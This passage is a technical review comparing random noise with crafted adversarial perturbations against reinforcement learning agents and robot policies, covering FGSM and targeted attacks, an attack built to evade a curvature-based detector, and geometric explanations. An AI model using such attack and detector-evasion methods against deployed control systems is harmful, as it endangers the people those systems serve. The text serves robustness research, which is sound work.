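$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A useful feature that fails the test on the right is a non-robust feature.

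To show that classifiers learn such features, Ilyas and colleagues slightly perturbed photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection with 10 classes, so that a classifier mistook each one for another class. They then relabeled each photograph as that wrong class, so a picture that looked like a dog might now be labeled "cat". They trained a new classifier on these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. It was right 63.3 percent of the time when they had chosen the new labels at random, compared with 10 percent for guessing. When they instead gave each class its own fixed wrong label, so that the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer, accuracy was still 43.7 percent. The perturbations must have contained real information about the classes.

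The theory also explains why perturbations transfer between networks. Two classifiers trained on similar images tend to learn the same faint patterns, so a perturbation that reverses those patterns makes both misclassify. Korkmaz applies this reasoning to agents, arguing that if a direction harms agents in several games, the games probably share non-robust features.

Korkmaz also found that reused directions often push the agent toward one action. Of the decisions that the perturbation changed in CrazyClimber, 71 percent switched to the same action. The share was 38 percent in BankHeist and 35 percent in JamesBond. In RoadRunner, 28 percent switched to one of two actions that both move the player left, although 18 actions were available. In TimePilot, the most common replacement accounted for only 19 percent. Korkmaz argues that a consistent shift suggests a feature that leads the policy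 to choose that action.

An attacker can also try to make the agent take a specific action. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), a survey, describes CopyCAT, a method that prepares one pattern for each action in advance. Each pattern maximises the average probability of its action over a set of recorded observations. The attacker then adds the pattern for the action they want.

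These shifts are good evidence that the direction determines the mistake, but weaker evidence that the direction is a useful feature of the game. In the linear policy above, adding $w_b$ always favours action $b$, whether or not that pattern helped the agent play. The relabelling experiment does test for useful features, because the new classifier has to learn something that works on ordinary photographs. Korkmaz did not run an equivalent test, such as training a new agent to copy the perturbed agent's actions and then checking whether it could play the unaltered game.

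The theory has also become more complicated for image classifiers. Ilyas and colleagues accepted that some perturbations might work for other reasons. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the relabelling experiment and got similar results (62.0 and 33.4 percent). They then checked whether each successful perturbation also affected four other networks trained in the same way. Perturbations that exploit features of the data should affect all of them, while those that exploit an accident in one network, which the team calls adversarial bugs, should not.

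When perturbations were limited to 1/255, or about 0.004, 64 percent of the successful ones hardly affected the other networks. At a limit of 8/255, the share fell to 0.2 percent. Crawford and colleagues conclude that very small perturbations often exploit bugs, while larger ones mostly exploit features.

If agents behave similarly, the 2017 perturbations of 0.001 may have worked because of accidents in individual networks, while the directions that work across games reflect something more general. None of these studies tested that on agents. The distinction matters for finding a remedy, because changing the games would do little about accidents in a network's weights. It matters less for the 2019 question, because an attacker has to find the right direction in both cases.

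### Detecting crafted directions by curvature

If crafting makes a perturbation special, it might leave a trace that random noise does not. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions*, looked for one in the curvature of the policy's loss, meaning how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the observation changes. They use the same loss $J$ as FGSM attacks on agents. They take a small step $\eta$ in a direction set by the signs of the gradient, and compare the actual loss with a straight-line prediction:

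$$\mathcal{L}(s) = J(s+\eta) - \big[J(s) + \nabla_s J(s)\cdot\eta\big]$$

$\mathcal{L}$ was usually negative on ordinary observations, meaning that the loss curved below the straight line, and it was clearly higher on crafted ones. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen attribute this difference to how attacks work. An attacker searches near one observation for a point where the policy strongly prefers a wrong action. If the loss for that action still curved sharply downward in some direction, the attacker could move that way and do better, so a finished attack should end where little downward curvature remains. Training adjusts the network's weights to suit many observations at once, so it does not flatten the loss around any particular one.

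The detector records the usual range of $\mathcal{L}$ during clean play and flags observations whose $\mathcal{L}$ falls too far outside that range. With the threshold set to flag 1 percent of clean observations by mistake, it caught at least 99 percent of FGSM perturbations in each of seven games. It caught 71 to 99 percent of Carlini-Wagner perturbations and 69 to 94 percent of elastic-net ones. When the researchers designed an attack to evade the detector while keeping at least 90 percent of the attack's effect, the detector still caught 38 to 85 percent.

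These results show that crafted observations differ from clean ones, but not that they differ from noisy ones, because Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen never measured $\mathcal{L}$ on observations with random noise added. They used random noise only in a simpler detector, which randomly perturbs each observation and measures how much the loss changes.

The missing test, scoring observations perturbed by noise of the same length as the crafted perturbations, would be easy to run. The explanation above gives no reason for noise to raise $\mathcal{L}$, because noise isn't found by a search. If the noisy observations scored like clean ones, that would support the view that crafted directions are special. If they scored like crafted ones, the detector might be responding to unfamiliar images in general.

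### What a single noise level leaves open

The main objection to this case is that Korkmaz set $\kappa$ at a level where Gaussian noise does no significant harm, which guaranteed the low impacts in the noise column. Those impacts confirm that the control worked, but they don't measure how well agents tolerate noise. The definition has the same limit, because it requires only that $v$ ruins the score at some size where random noise does not. An agent can meet it and still fail badly under slightly stronger noise.

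Kos and Song's Pong agent tolerated faint noise but played far worse when the noise was two and a half times as strong. Inkawhich and colleagues' finding that uniform noise hurts Atari agents is therefore compatible with all of Korkmaz's measurements. It is also consistent with the linear proof, because random noise on the order of a hundred times longer than the crafted vector could also change the agent's choice.

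Testing crafted perturbations at only one size can also make an agent look more robust than it is. In *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, a DQN agent with a defence against crafted perturbations won every game of Pong by the maximum margin when their size was limited to 0.01. When the limit was 0.02, the fixed perturbations made it lose by nearly the maximum margin.

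A more informative measure would be the ratio between two thresholds:

$$\text{Advantage of crafting} = \frac{\epsilon_{\text{noise}}}{\epsilon_{\text{crafted}}}$$

Here each $\epsilon$ is the smallest size at which that kind of change halves the agent's score. A ratio near 1 would mean crafting hardly matters, while a ratio of 100 would mean noise has to be 100 times larger to do the same harm. Korkmaz's results imply a ratio above 1 in most of the games, but the ratio could be 3 or 300. Korkmaz also gives no numerical value for $\kappa$, so readers can't compare the noise in these experiments with the levels that harmed agents in other studies.

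## How random and crafted perturbations compare at equal size

Since 2017, several teams have tested random and crafted perturbations of equal size on the same agent, mostly on Atari games. The strongest crafted attack nearly always did more harm than random noise. The harm from noise varied much more, from no loss of score to a loss of more than half.

### The first comparison, on Pong

In 2017, Kos and Song trained an A3C agent on Pong until it consistently earned the best possible score, then altered every frame it saw. The frames were 42 by 42 pixels, a quarter of the usual pixel count. Random noise began to ruin the agent's play when its maximum size was between 0.02 and 0.05, while adversarial perturbations made with FGSM succeeded at 0.001.

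They call FGSM "an order of magnitude" more effective than noise in their introduction, but "orders of magnitude" more effective in their results. Their experiment supports a claim between these two, because noise had to be more than 20 times as large as the FGSM perturbation to do similar harm. The true ratio could be above 100, but showing that would require testing FGSM at smaller sizes.

Even the figure of 20 is uncertain, because noise with a maximum of $\beta$ also brightened every frame:

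$$u_i = \frac{\beta}{2} + v_i, \qquad v_i \sim \mathrm{Uniform}\!\left(-\frac{\beta}{2}, \frac{\beta}{2}\right)$$

The average squared change to a pixel is $\beta^2/3$, of which the brightening contributes $\beta^2/4$ and the random part $\beta^2/12$. Uniform brightening therefore makes up three quarters of the change, measured by squared length. At a maximum of 0.05, frames were 0.025 brighter on average, with random variation of up to 0.025 either way. The brightening alone might have ruined the agent's play. If the random part caused the failure, the harmful noise was only half the stated size, and the ratio of 20 falls to 10. Testing the two parts separately would show which was responsible.

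Kos and Song also varied how often they attacked, with epsilon fixed at 0.001. Perturbing only every tenth frame had little effect. Computing a perturbation on every tenth frame and reusing it on the next nine worked as well as computing a new one for each frame, so a perturbation could work on frames it wasn't computed for.

They then attacked only when the agent expected a high future reward. This attack used about 120 perturbations per episode and was very effective, whereas about 125 evenly spaced perturbations were not. Two attacks can match in size and frequency and still differ greatly in the harm they do. A random control for a timed attack should add noise at the same moments as the attack.

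### Atari scores at equal size

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) ran a larger comparison in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, testing seven DQN agents and six A2C agents over 1,000 episodes per condition. Their random control was coin-flip noise, which is as large as a full FGSM perturbation in both norms. One part of their own attack learns by trial and error which changes to the agent's behaviour will lower its score most over the whole game, and the other computes the pixel changes that push the agent towards that behaviour.

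*Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also from 2021, covers DQN, A2C and PPO agents on four games, but with only five episodes per condition. Its strongest attack first trains a second agent to score as badly as possible, then perturbs the victim's observations so that the victim imitates that agent. The team scaled its limit on the perturbation's L2 norm as Huang and colleagues did, so a limit of 0.014 corresponds to a typical change of about 0.014 per pixel.

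The table shows selected results from both studies, with the L-infinity rows from Sun and colleagues and the L2 rows from the other. "Crafted" is the lowest score under any crafted attack. The last two columns give the loss as a share of the largest possible loss, taking the worst score as −21 in Pong and 0 in the other games.

| Agent and game | Norm | Size | Clean score | Random noise | Crafted | Lost to noise | Lost to crafted |
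|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, Pong | L-infinity | 0.0002 | 21 | 21 | −21 | 0% | 100% |
| DQN, Seaquest | L-infinity | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 8,177 | 2,304 | 23% | 78% |
| DQN, RoadRunner | L-infinity | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 44,725 | 0 | 3% | 100% |
| A2C, Breakout | L-infinity | 0.0005 | 356 | 355 | 44 | 0% | 88% |
| A2C, Seaquest | L-infinity | 0.005 | 1,752 | 1,752 | 4 | 0% | 100% |
| DQN, Pong | L2 | 0.004 | 20.5 | 19.9 | −21 | 1% | 100% |
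| DQN, Qbert | L2 | 0.007 | 9,402 | 7,380 | 14 | 22% | 100% |
| DQN, Space Invaders | L2 | 0.012 | 509 | 217 | 0 | 57% | 100% |
| DQN, BeamRider | L2 | 0.014 | 2,252 | 976 | 7 | 57% | 100% |
| A2C, BeamRider | L2 | 0.014 | 15,222 | 14,939 | 188 | 2% | 99% |
| PPO, Space Invaders | L2 | 0.014 | 952 | 769 | 166 | 19% | 83% |

Crafted perturbations did more damage than random noise in every row, but noise alone also did substantial damage to some DQN agents. The loss of 2,473 points on Seaquest, based on 1,000 episodes, is too large to be chance. It is nearly 20 times its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference between two such averages. The five-episode results are less certain. If the published spreads are standard deviations between episodes, the DQN agent's loss to noise on Space Invaders is over four times its standard error and probably real, while the PPO agent's is only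 1.4 times and could easily be chance.

These losses support what Inkawhich and colleagues reported in 2019, because their DQN agents also played Space Invaders and Seaquest. If they had tested only DQN on Pong with noise this faint, they would probably have found no problem.

The effect of noise depends on the agent as well as the game. On BeamRider, the DQN agent lost 57 percent of its score to noise, while the A2C agent lost 2 percent to noise of the same size. On Seaquest, the DQN agent lost 23 percent, while the A2C agent lost nothing to noise ten times as large.

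Skill does not explain these differences either. The more noise-tolerant agent played much better than the other on BeamRider but much worse on Seaquest. It was an A2C agent in both games, but two pairs of agents are too few to show that the algorithm was responsible, especially since the A2C agents had also trained for longer.

Some crafted attacks did no better than noise. One common method pushes the agent's action probabilities as far as possible from their usual values, whether or not the new actions are bad. The DQN agent scored 190 points on Space Invaders under a ten-step version of this attack and 217 under noise, a difference well within chance. When Sun and colleagues used a similar method on a DQN agent playing Boxing, the agent scored 95 under both the attack and the noise.

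They also tried an older attack that learns directly how to change every pixel. It failed to find good perturbations in the training time they allowed, and the DQN agent still scored 8,152 points on Seaquest, almost exactly its score under random noise. A tie between noise and one attack may therefore mean only that the attack is weak. That is also a likely explanation for the ties Zhao and colleagues found when they attacked agents through a separate prediction model.

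### Changes too small for an 8-bit frame

Many of these perturbations are too small for an 8-bit frame to store, because rounding undoes any change to a stored pixel value that is smaller than half the gap between brightness levels:

$$|\delta_i| < \frac{1}{2 \times 255} \approx 0.002$$

Comparing crafted and random perturbations of equal size is an unusually clean test of whether agents fail simply because their input is unfamiliar. For an agent trained only on 8-bit frames, a crafted change of 0.0005 and a change that randomly adds or subtracts 0.0005 at each pixel both move every pixel the same distance, to a value the agent never saw in training.

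Eleven of the 13 comparisons by Sun and colleagues used limits below this threshold. Noise lowered the score by less than 4 percent in ten of them and by 23 percent in the other, DQN on Seaquest. The strongest crafted attack lowered the score by more than two thirds in all eleven. Most of these agents could evidently handle values between the usual brightness levels, as long as the changes did not form a harmful pattern.

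One possible objection is that the agent also sees in-between pixel values during training if the program shrinks frames by averaging neighbouring pixels and doesn't round the result. Tiny changes would then be less unfamiliar to the agent, but this would apply equally to random and crafted perturbations, so it wouldn't explain why they do different amounts of damage.

Rounding also limits the practical threat from the smallest attacks. An attacker could make a change of 0.0002 only with access to the numbers after the system has rounded them.

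Larger crafted changes survive rounding, and they still do more harm than noise of the same size. Noise of 0.005 did not reduce the A2C agent's performance on Seaquest, but a crafted perturbation of that size wiped out nearly all of it. In *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, noise of 0.01 did no significant harm, while every crafted attack of that size completely destroyed the performance of every agent except the PPO agent playing Freeway.

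### Driving and robot policies

Noise that ruins an Atari agent's performance can be harmless to an agent that sees different images. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) tested a DQN agent that drives a simulated racing car from 84-by-84 images. Without perturbations, the agent earned a reward of 571 in its first 500 frames. FGSM cut this to about 6 at an L-infinity limit of either 0.05 or 0.10.

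The team also averaged the gradients from the first 10 frames to make a single crafted pattern, which they added to every later frame. The reward fell to about 9 at both the 0.05 and 0.10 limits. With random noise instead, the agent earned 582 at 0.05 and 584 at 0.10, slightly more than with no noise. Noise with a maximum of 0.05 severely degraded Kos and Song's Pong agent.

More recent comparisons use vision-language-action models, which control robots using camera images and a written instruction. These models usually learn from demonstrations instead of rewards, so they are only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) reports attacks on one such model, OpenVLA, in simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. OpenVLA failed 23.5 percent of the time with no interference, 39.5 percent with an ordinary patch placed in the image and 100 percent with an optimised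 patch. The ordinary patch therefore raised the failure rate about a fifth as much as the optimised patch did.

An attack can also do lasting damage by leaving the robot in a bad position. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured this in a newer version of OpenVLA in *Beyond Patch Removal*. They put a 50-by-50-pixel patch in both camera views, removed it after a while and checked whether the robot could still finish its task in the time left. As a control, they used a random patch of the same size in the same place. When the crafted patch stayed for five more blocks of movements, or two seconds, after it began to affect the robot's actions, 36.2 percent of episodes were still recoverable, compared with 95.7 percent for the random patch.

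That gap arises partly because timing began when the crafted patch shifted the robot's actions by an amount that random patches almost never reached, so the crafted patch was by definition having a large effect. Larger action errors might explain all of the extra harm.

To check, the team ran the robot without a patch and added random errors directly to its movements, equal in size to the errors the crafted patch had caused. After the same two seconds, 89.9 percent of episodes were recoverable. When the random errors kept one random direction throughout an episode, the figure was 87.0 percent. The errors caused by the crafted patch therefore did far more harm than random errors of the same size and persistence.

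Crafting can also make a perturbation less harmful than random noise. *Benchmarking Without Teaching* (2026) examines how to publish robot demonstrations that people can use to test existing policies but not to train new ones. At a limit of 8/255, or about 0.031, coin-flip noise raised an existing policy's action error by 66 percent. A pattern designed to spare existing policies changed it by only 3.8 percent, yet new policies trained on images with that pattern never succeeded at the task. Noise of this size can therefore make a robot policy less accurate, although the increase in action error doesn't show how many tasks the robot would fail.

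### How the chosen size decides the verdict

The answer to the question from 2019 can change with the size at which a researcher chooses to test. Write the gap between an agent's scores under the two kinds of change as

$$G(\epsilon) = R_{\text{noise}}(\epsilon) - R_{\text{crafted}}(\epsilon)$$

Crafting appears to matter only at intermediate perturbation sizes. $G$ is close to zero at very small sizes, where neither kind of perturbation does any harm, and at very large sizes, where both reduce the score to its minimum.

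Results on Pong show that testing at a single perturbation size can be misleading. At 0.0002, noise did nothing to the DQN agent of Sun and colleagues while their attack made it lose every point, so someone who tested only at that size would conclude that noise is harmless. At 0.05, noise severely degraded the play of Kos and Song's A3C agent and left little further damage for an attack to do, which might lead someone who tested only at that size to conclude that crafting is unnecessary.

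Researchers often choose the perturbation size for reasons unrelated to noise. Sun and colleagues set a separate limit for each agent, between 0.0002 and 0.005, in a study designed to compare crafted attacks. Small limits suit that purpose because at large ones every attack reduces the agent to the minimum score, so they all look equally strong. But small limits also make it likely that noise will look harmless.

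*Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses perturbation size limits from 0.001 to 0.014, and noise did more harm towards the upper end. Noise lowered the score by more than 5 percent in only one of the seven comparisons at 0.008 or below, but in four of the five at 0.012 or above. However, the team used different limits for different games and tested Space Invaders only at the higher ones, so differences between the games may explain some of this pattern.

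Dividing the size of the noise that halves the score by the size of the crafted perturbation that does the same avoids this problem, but the published numbers give only lower bounds for this ratio. For Kos and Song's agent, it is probably above 20, or above 10 if only the random part of their noise counts. Across the nine agents in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, noise of 0.01 was too small to halve the score, while a fixed crafted pattern of 0.004 was large enough, so the ratio is above 2.5.

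The gap in reward was very large for the driving agent, but the data show only that the ratio is above 2, because even the smallest attack that Pan and colleagues tried was devastating. These figures mostly reflect the range of perturbation sizes that the researchers tested.

Two studies of DQN on Pong together suggest a much larger ratio. One agent withstood noise of 0.01, and the other lost completely to a crafted perturbation of 0.0002. If the two agents were equally robust, the ratio would be above 50, but they came from different teams and may not have been.

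The type of noise also matters, because different types can differ in length within the same L-infinity limit. The uniform noise in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* is only about 58 percent as long as the coin-flip noise in *SAJA*. *Diffusion Policy Attacker* (2024), which concerns robot policies that produce movements by gradually refining random ones, uses Gaussian noise cut off at the limit, which is about 72 percent as long as the coin-flip noise.

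Switching from uniform to coin-flip noise could therefore change the ratio by a factor of about 1.7. That would barely matter for a ratio of 50, but it could reverse the conclusion for an agent whose ratio is close to 1.

Properly measuring the ratio between the sizes of noise and crafted perturbation that do the same harm requires plotting scores against size for both. The crafted curve has to start at sizes too small to do harm, and the noise curve has to continue until noise halves the score. Three of the Atari studies plotted scores against size. The curves in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* stop at 0.01, before noise does any significant damage. Sun and colleagues plotted three games each for DQN and A2C, and *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* has curves for all three of its training algorithms,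 based on 50 episodes instead of five. Both teams used their curves to show which crafted attack was strongest, and neither calculated the ratio.

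## The case that both failures have one geometric cause

An agent changes its action when its observation crosses a decision boundary, the surface in input space where the agent rates two actions equally best. On this view, noise and crafted perturbations both push observations across the same boundary, which lies close to almost every ordinary observation. A crafted perturbation moves the observation directly toward the boundary, while random noise spreads its movement over thousands of irrelevant directions and so has to be much larger to cross it. If this is right, the difference in the size needed should depend mainly on how many numbers make up the observation.

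### Evidence from image classifiers

The idea comes from research on networks that label photographs. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) showed that a classifier's tolerance of random noise is clearly distinct from its tolerance of crafted perturbations. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) calculated the size of the difference. If the nearest decision boundary is flat and lies at a Euclidean distance $r$ from an image made of $d$ numbers, moving the image in a random direction changes its label only after a distance of roughly $\sqrt{d}\,r$.

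They also considered an attacker who can use only $m$ randomly chosen directions but can combine them in the most harmful way. This attacker needs a perturbation of length $\sqrt{d/m}\,r$. With 1 percent of the directions, the attacker needs a perturbation only ten times the minimum length, which may still be too faint to see.

Fawzi and colleagues tested the formula on four image networks, using 1,000 images for each. They let the attacker use between a hundredth and a quarter of the directions, and the average perturbation length needed to change the classification was within 10 percent of the prediction. Their table does not include purely random noise, where $m = 1$. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extends the theory to uniform noise under other limits on its size, including L-infinity, and reports that the theory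 accurately predicts how deep image classifiers respond.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, ran the argument in the other direction. They started from a classifier's errors under noise and predicted how close the nearest crafted error must be. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each input causes errors a fraction $\mu$ of the time, and the boundary is flat, its distance is

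$$r = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so an error rate of 1 percent gives $r = 2.33\sigma$. A CIFAR-10 photograph contains 3,072 numbers, and noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ moves it a distance of about 5.54. If 1 percent of such moves cause an error, there must also be an error only 0.23 from the original photograph. For an Atari observation, noise with $\sigma = 0.01$ has a length of 1.68. If that noise changed 1 percent of an agent's decisions, the decision boundary would be 0.023 from the original observation, 72 times closer than the noisy one.

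For most images, the nearest error that Ford and colleagues could find was about as far away as the formula predicted, though single images could differ more. For one CIFAR-10 image, the formula predicted a distance of 0.081 and the attack found an error at 0.159. For one image from ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, the formula predicted 0.246. The attack found the predicted kind of error at 0.189, but a search for any wrong label found one at 0.024.

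Training experiments also point to a common cause. Training CIFAR-10 classifiers on crafted perturbations made them more tolerant of noise, and training them on noise moved the decision boundary further from the inputs. Other researchers had already shown that several published defences were ineffective against crafted perturbations, and these defences didn't help against noise either.

### The linear calculation for an agent

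The same reasoning gives a prediction for agents. Let $M$ be the margin, the lead of the agent's preferred action over the runner-up, and let $g$ be the gradient of $M$, which measures how much $M$ changes with each input. Suppose $M$ changes linearly with the inputs and only these two actions matter.

FGSM moves every input by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction reduces the margin, so input $i$ contributes a loss of $\epsilon|g_i|$. Under uniform noise between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, the contribution of input $i$ averages zero and has a variance of $\epsilon^2 g_i^2/3$. Adding up the inputs gives

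$$\text{FGSM shift} = \epsilon\,\|g\|_1 \qquad\qquad \text{standard deviation under noise} = \frac{\epsilon\,\|g\|_2}{\sqrt{3}}$$

where $\|g\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. The ratio between the two is $\sqrt{3}\,\|g\|_1/\|g\|_2$. If the entries follow a bell curve centred on zero, their average absolute value is about 0.80 of their standard deviation, and for $n$ inputs the ratio is

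$$\sqrt{3}\times\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\times\sqrt{n} \approx 1.38\sqrt{n}$$

The ratio is about 5 for a robot with 11 inputs, 58 for a single 42-by-42 frame and 232 for a full Atari observation. The earlier figure of 290 assumed that every input had equal weight, which gives the highest possible ratio. A coin-flip noise vector is longer than a uniform one, so its ratio is only $0.80\sqrt{n}$, or 134 for Atari.

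The ratio is also the number of standard deviations by which a draw of uniform noise would have to exceed the average to produce the FGSM perturbation by luck. For the 11-input robot, roughly one draw in 90 moves the margin at least half as far as FGSM does. For an Atari agent, half the FGSM shift is 116 standard deviations from the average, so random noise will practically never produce it.

The estimate of 232 assumes that the agent's choice depends on pixels all over the screen. If it depends on only 100 of the 28,224 numbers, the ratio falls to about 14, and if it depends on only 12, the ratio falls to about 5. FGSM still changes every pixel by $\epsilon$, but most of those changes have no effect. A Pong agent whose choice depended only on the ball and paddles might therefore be almost as vulnerable to noise as a small robot.

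This happens only when the limit applies to each pixel. Under an L2 limit, an attacker can put the whole perturbation into the pixels the agent uses. The crafted shift therefore stays about 168 times as large as the random one, as in Korkmaz's linear policy, no matter how few pixels those are.

### Pong and BankHeist

The predicted ratio of 58 applies to Kos and Song's Pong agent, which received 42-by-42 frames. Their noise also brightened the screen, but if positive and negative gradient entries are equally common, it typically moves the margin as far as symmetric noise with the same maximum. Noise became harmful between 0.02 and 0.05, so FGSM should have become harmful between about 0.0003 and 0.0009. FGSM succeeded at 0.001, the smallest size they tested, which fits the prediction but would also fit a ratio of 500. Testing FGSM at 0.0001, where the calculation predicts little harm, would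 have been more informative.

Results from Sun and colleagues on the Atari game BankHeist fit the single-cause explanation less well. Coin-flip noise of 3/255 lowered an A2C agent's average score by 13 percent, from 1,228 to 1,064. With a ratio of 134, a crafted perturbation of about 0.0001 should move the margin as far as this noise does. Yet at 1/255, about 45 times that size, an attack that lowered the probability of the agent's preferred action reduced the score by only 21 percent. The same attack reduced it by 43 percent at 3/255, so its effect had not levelled off at 1/255.

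The real ratio for this agent and attack is therefore probably well below 134. A gradient concentrated in a few pixels would lower it. The attack may also have done less damage than it could have, because it didn't control which action replaced the preferred one. The strongest attack in the study did control this, and it lowered the agent's score by 64 percent at 1/255. The agent also chose its actions at random according to their probabilities, so crossing the boundary changed its behaviour gradually.

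### Simulated robots with few inputs

Simulated robots offer a wider test because their numbers of inputs differ greatly. Sun and colleagues report results for PPO agents that control four such robots and earn reward mainly for moving forward. The agents receive measurements such as joint angles and speeds instead of images. The figures for noise first appeared in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, where the noise was uniform. The last row of the table covers a larger robot, Humanoid, which Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) tested in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. All averages are over 50 episodes. The perturbation limits apply to normalised inputs, so they aren't comparable with limits on pixel values.

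| Robot | Inputs | Size | Clean score | Random noise | Lost to noise | Strongest crafted attack | Predicted ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 34% | 160 | 5 |
| Walker | 17 | 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 33% | 804 | 6 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 23% | −660 | 6 |
| Ant | 111 | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 7% | −2,580 | 15 |
| Humanoid | 376 | 0.075 | 5,271 | 5,648 | none | 884 | 27 |

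Noise hurt performance least in the robots with the most inputs, as the theory predicts, while crafted attacks ruined the performance of all five. Ant's performance fell much less than Hopper's, even though the noise applied to Ant was twice as large.

However, the ratio doesn't predict each robot's loss well. Dividing the noise size by the ratio gives the size of crafted perturbation that should move the agent's output equally far. This is about 0.026 for HalfCheetah, 0.016 for Hopper, 0.010 for Ant, 0.009 for Walker and 0.003 for Humanoid. Humanoid has the lowest value and lost nothing, but Walker lost 33 percent and Ant lost 7 percent, even though their values are nearly equal. Walker may have lost more because a two-legged robot falls over more easily than a four-legged one.

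The Hopper result is also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues tested what appears to be the same Hopper agent, with the same clean score and spread, and noise of the same size lowered its score by only 8 percent. The two scores under noise differ by more than five times the standard error, so chance differences between episodes can't explain the discrepancy. There is a similar discrepancy for a Hopper agent trained for robustness, which lost 27 percent of its score in the 2021 results and none in the 2020 results. The noise or the test procedure probably differed. With the 8 percent figure, Hopper loses about as much as Ant, and the trend across the robots is much weaker.

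These robots also have no decision boundaries in the strict sense, because their actions are continuous values, such as how hard to turn each joint. Even faint noise therefore changes every action slightly. The calculation still predicts the size of that change, but whether the robot falls depends on its balance.

### One wrong action in a long episode

A classifier makes one decision per photograph, but an agent may make thousands per game. If the agent's margin is always three times the standard deviation of the shift that noise causes, noise changes 0.13 percent of its decisions. That rate would barely affect a classifier's accuracy, but in an episode of 2,000 decisions it means about 2.7 wrong actions on average. If the errors are independent, 93 percent of episodes contain at least one.

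The damage depends on whether the agent can recover from a wrong action. Noise that changes only 0.13 percent of decisions ruins nearly every episode if a single wrong action ends the game, but it may do no harm if the agent can correct its mistake on the next frame.

If one error is fatal, noise ruins half of all 2,000-step episodes when the margin is about 3.4 standard deviations. The noise then needs to be only 68 times as large as the smallest crafted perturbation that crosses the boundary, rather than 232 times.

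The number of errors also rises steeply with noise. A margin equal to five standard deviations of the noise at a level of 0.02 equals only two at 0.05, so the share of wrong decisions rises from less than one in a million to one in 44. This could explain why Kos and Song's agent went from playing well to playing badly within that range.

Zhang and colleagues proved a limit on the harm that changed actions can do over time. Let $D$ be the largest change that any allowed perturbation can make to the agent's action probabilities in any state, measured from 0 to 1. Let $R_{\max}$ be the largest possible reward or penalty at one step, and let $\gamma$ be the factor by which the agent discounts each later reward. Then

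$$\text{loss of expected reward} \le 2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{\max}\, D$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the limit is about $19{,}800\,R_{\max}D$. But total discounted reward can vary by at most $200\,R_{\max}$, so the theorem is informative only if $D$ is below about 0.01. A DQN agent either keeps its action or changes it, so $D$ is 0 or 1. If a perturbation can change the agent's action in even one state, the theorem guarantees nothing, though the actual loss could still be small.

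DQN agents may be especially easy to push across a decision boundary. Sun and colleagues attacked a Pong agent and a CIFAR-10 classifier with a similar network, trying to force a randomly chosen wrong output each time. With perturbations limited to 0.005, the attack always succeeded on the agent but succeeded only 15 percent of the time on the classifier. They argue that training pushes a classifier to score the correct label far above the others, whereas a DQN only has to estimate each action's future reward. In many Pong frames the ball is far away and the actions are worth almost the same, so even a perfect estimate leaves a small margin between them.

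This makes it easier for both noise and crafted perturbations to change the agent's action, but the resulting errors may lose different amounts of reward. A DQN agent's margin is its own estimate of how much reward it would lose by taking the second-best action once. Noise mostly changes decisions with small margins, so if the estimates are accurate, most of the errors it causes lose little reward. An attacker can also change decisions with large margins, where mistakes lose more.

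### Objections to a single cause

Real boundaries may not be flat, but Fawzi and colleagues proved that their result also holds for curved boundaries, provided the curvature is slight. For purely random noise on an Atari observation, their condition requires the boundary's radius of curvature to be at least 140,000 times the distance from the observation to the boundary. The result can still hold when this condition isn't met. Their plots for image classifiers show boundaries that are nearly flat except where several meet, but these plots don't establish that an agent's boundaries meet the condition.

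Kos and Song found signs that the boundaries between an agent's actions can be ragged. They mapped their Pong agent's actions around one frame, moving in the FGSM direction and a random direction at right angles to it. The actions formed a patchwork instead of two regions with a clean border, even after the researchers merged actions that have the same effect. But they sampled only seven actions at each point and plotted the most common one. If two actions had nearly equal probabilities, random sampling alone could produce such a patchwork, so the map doesn't prove that the boundary itself is ragged.

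Ford and colleagues used a mathematical result that holds whatever the shape of the boundary. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ causes errors at a rate $\mu$ below one half, the median distance from a noisy image to the nearest error is at most $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Frequent errors under noise therefore guarantee that small crafted perturbations exist, at least for images that are already noisy. But such perturbations can also exist when errors under noise are rare, because a thin region of errors could reach very close to an image yet occupy so little space that noise almost never lands in it.

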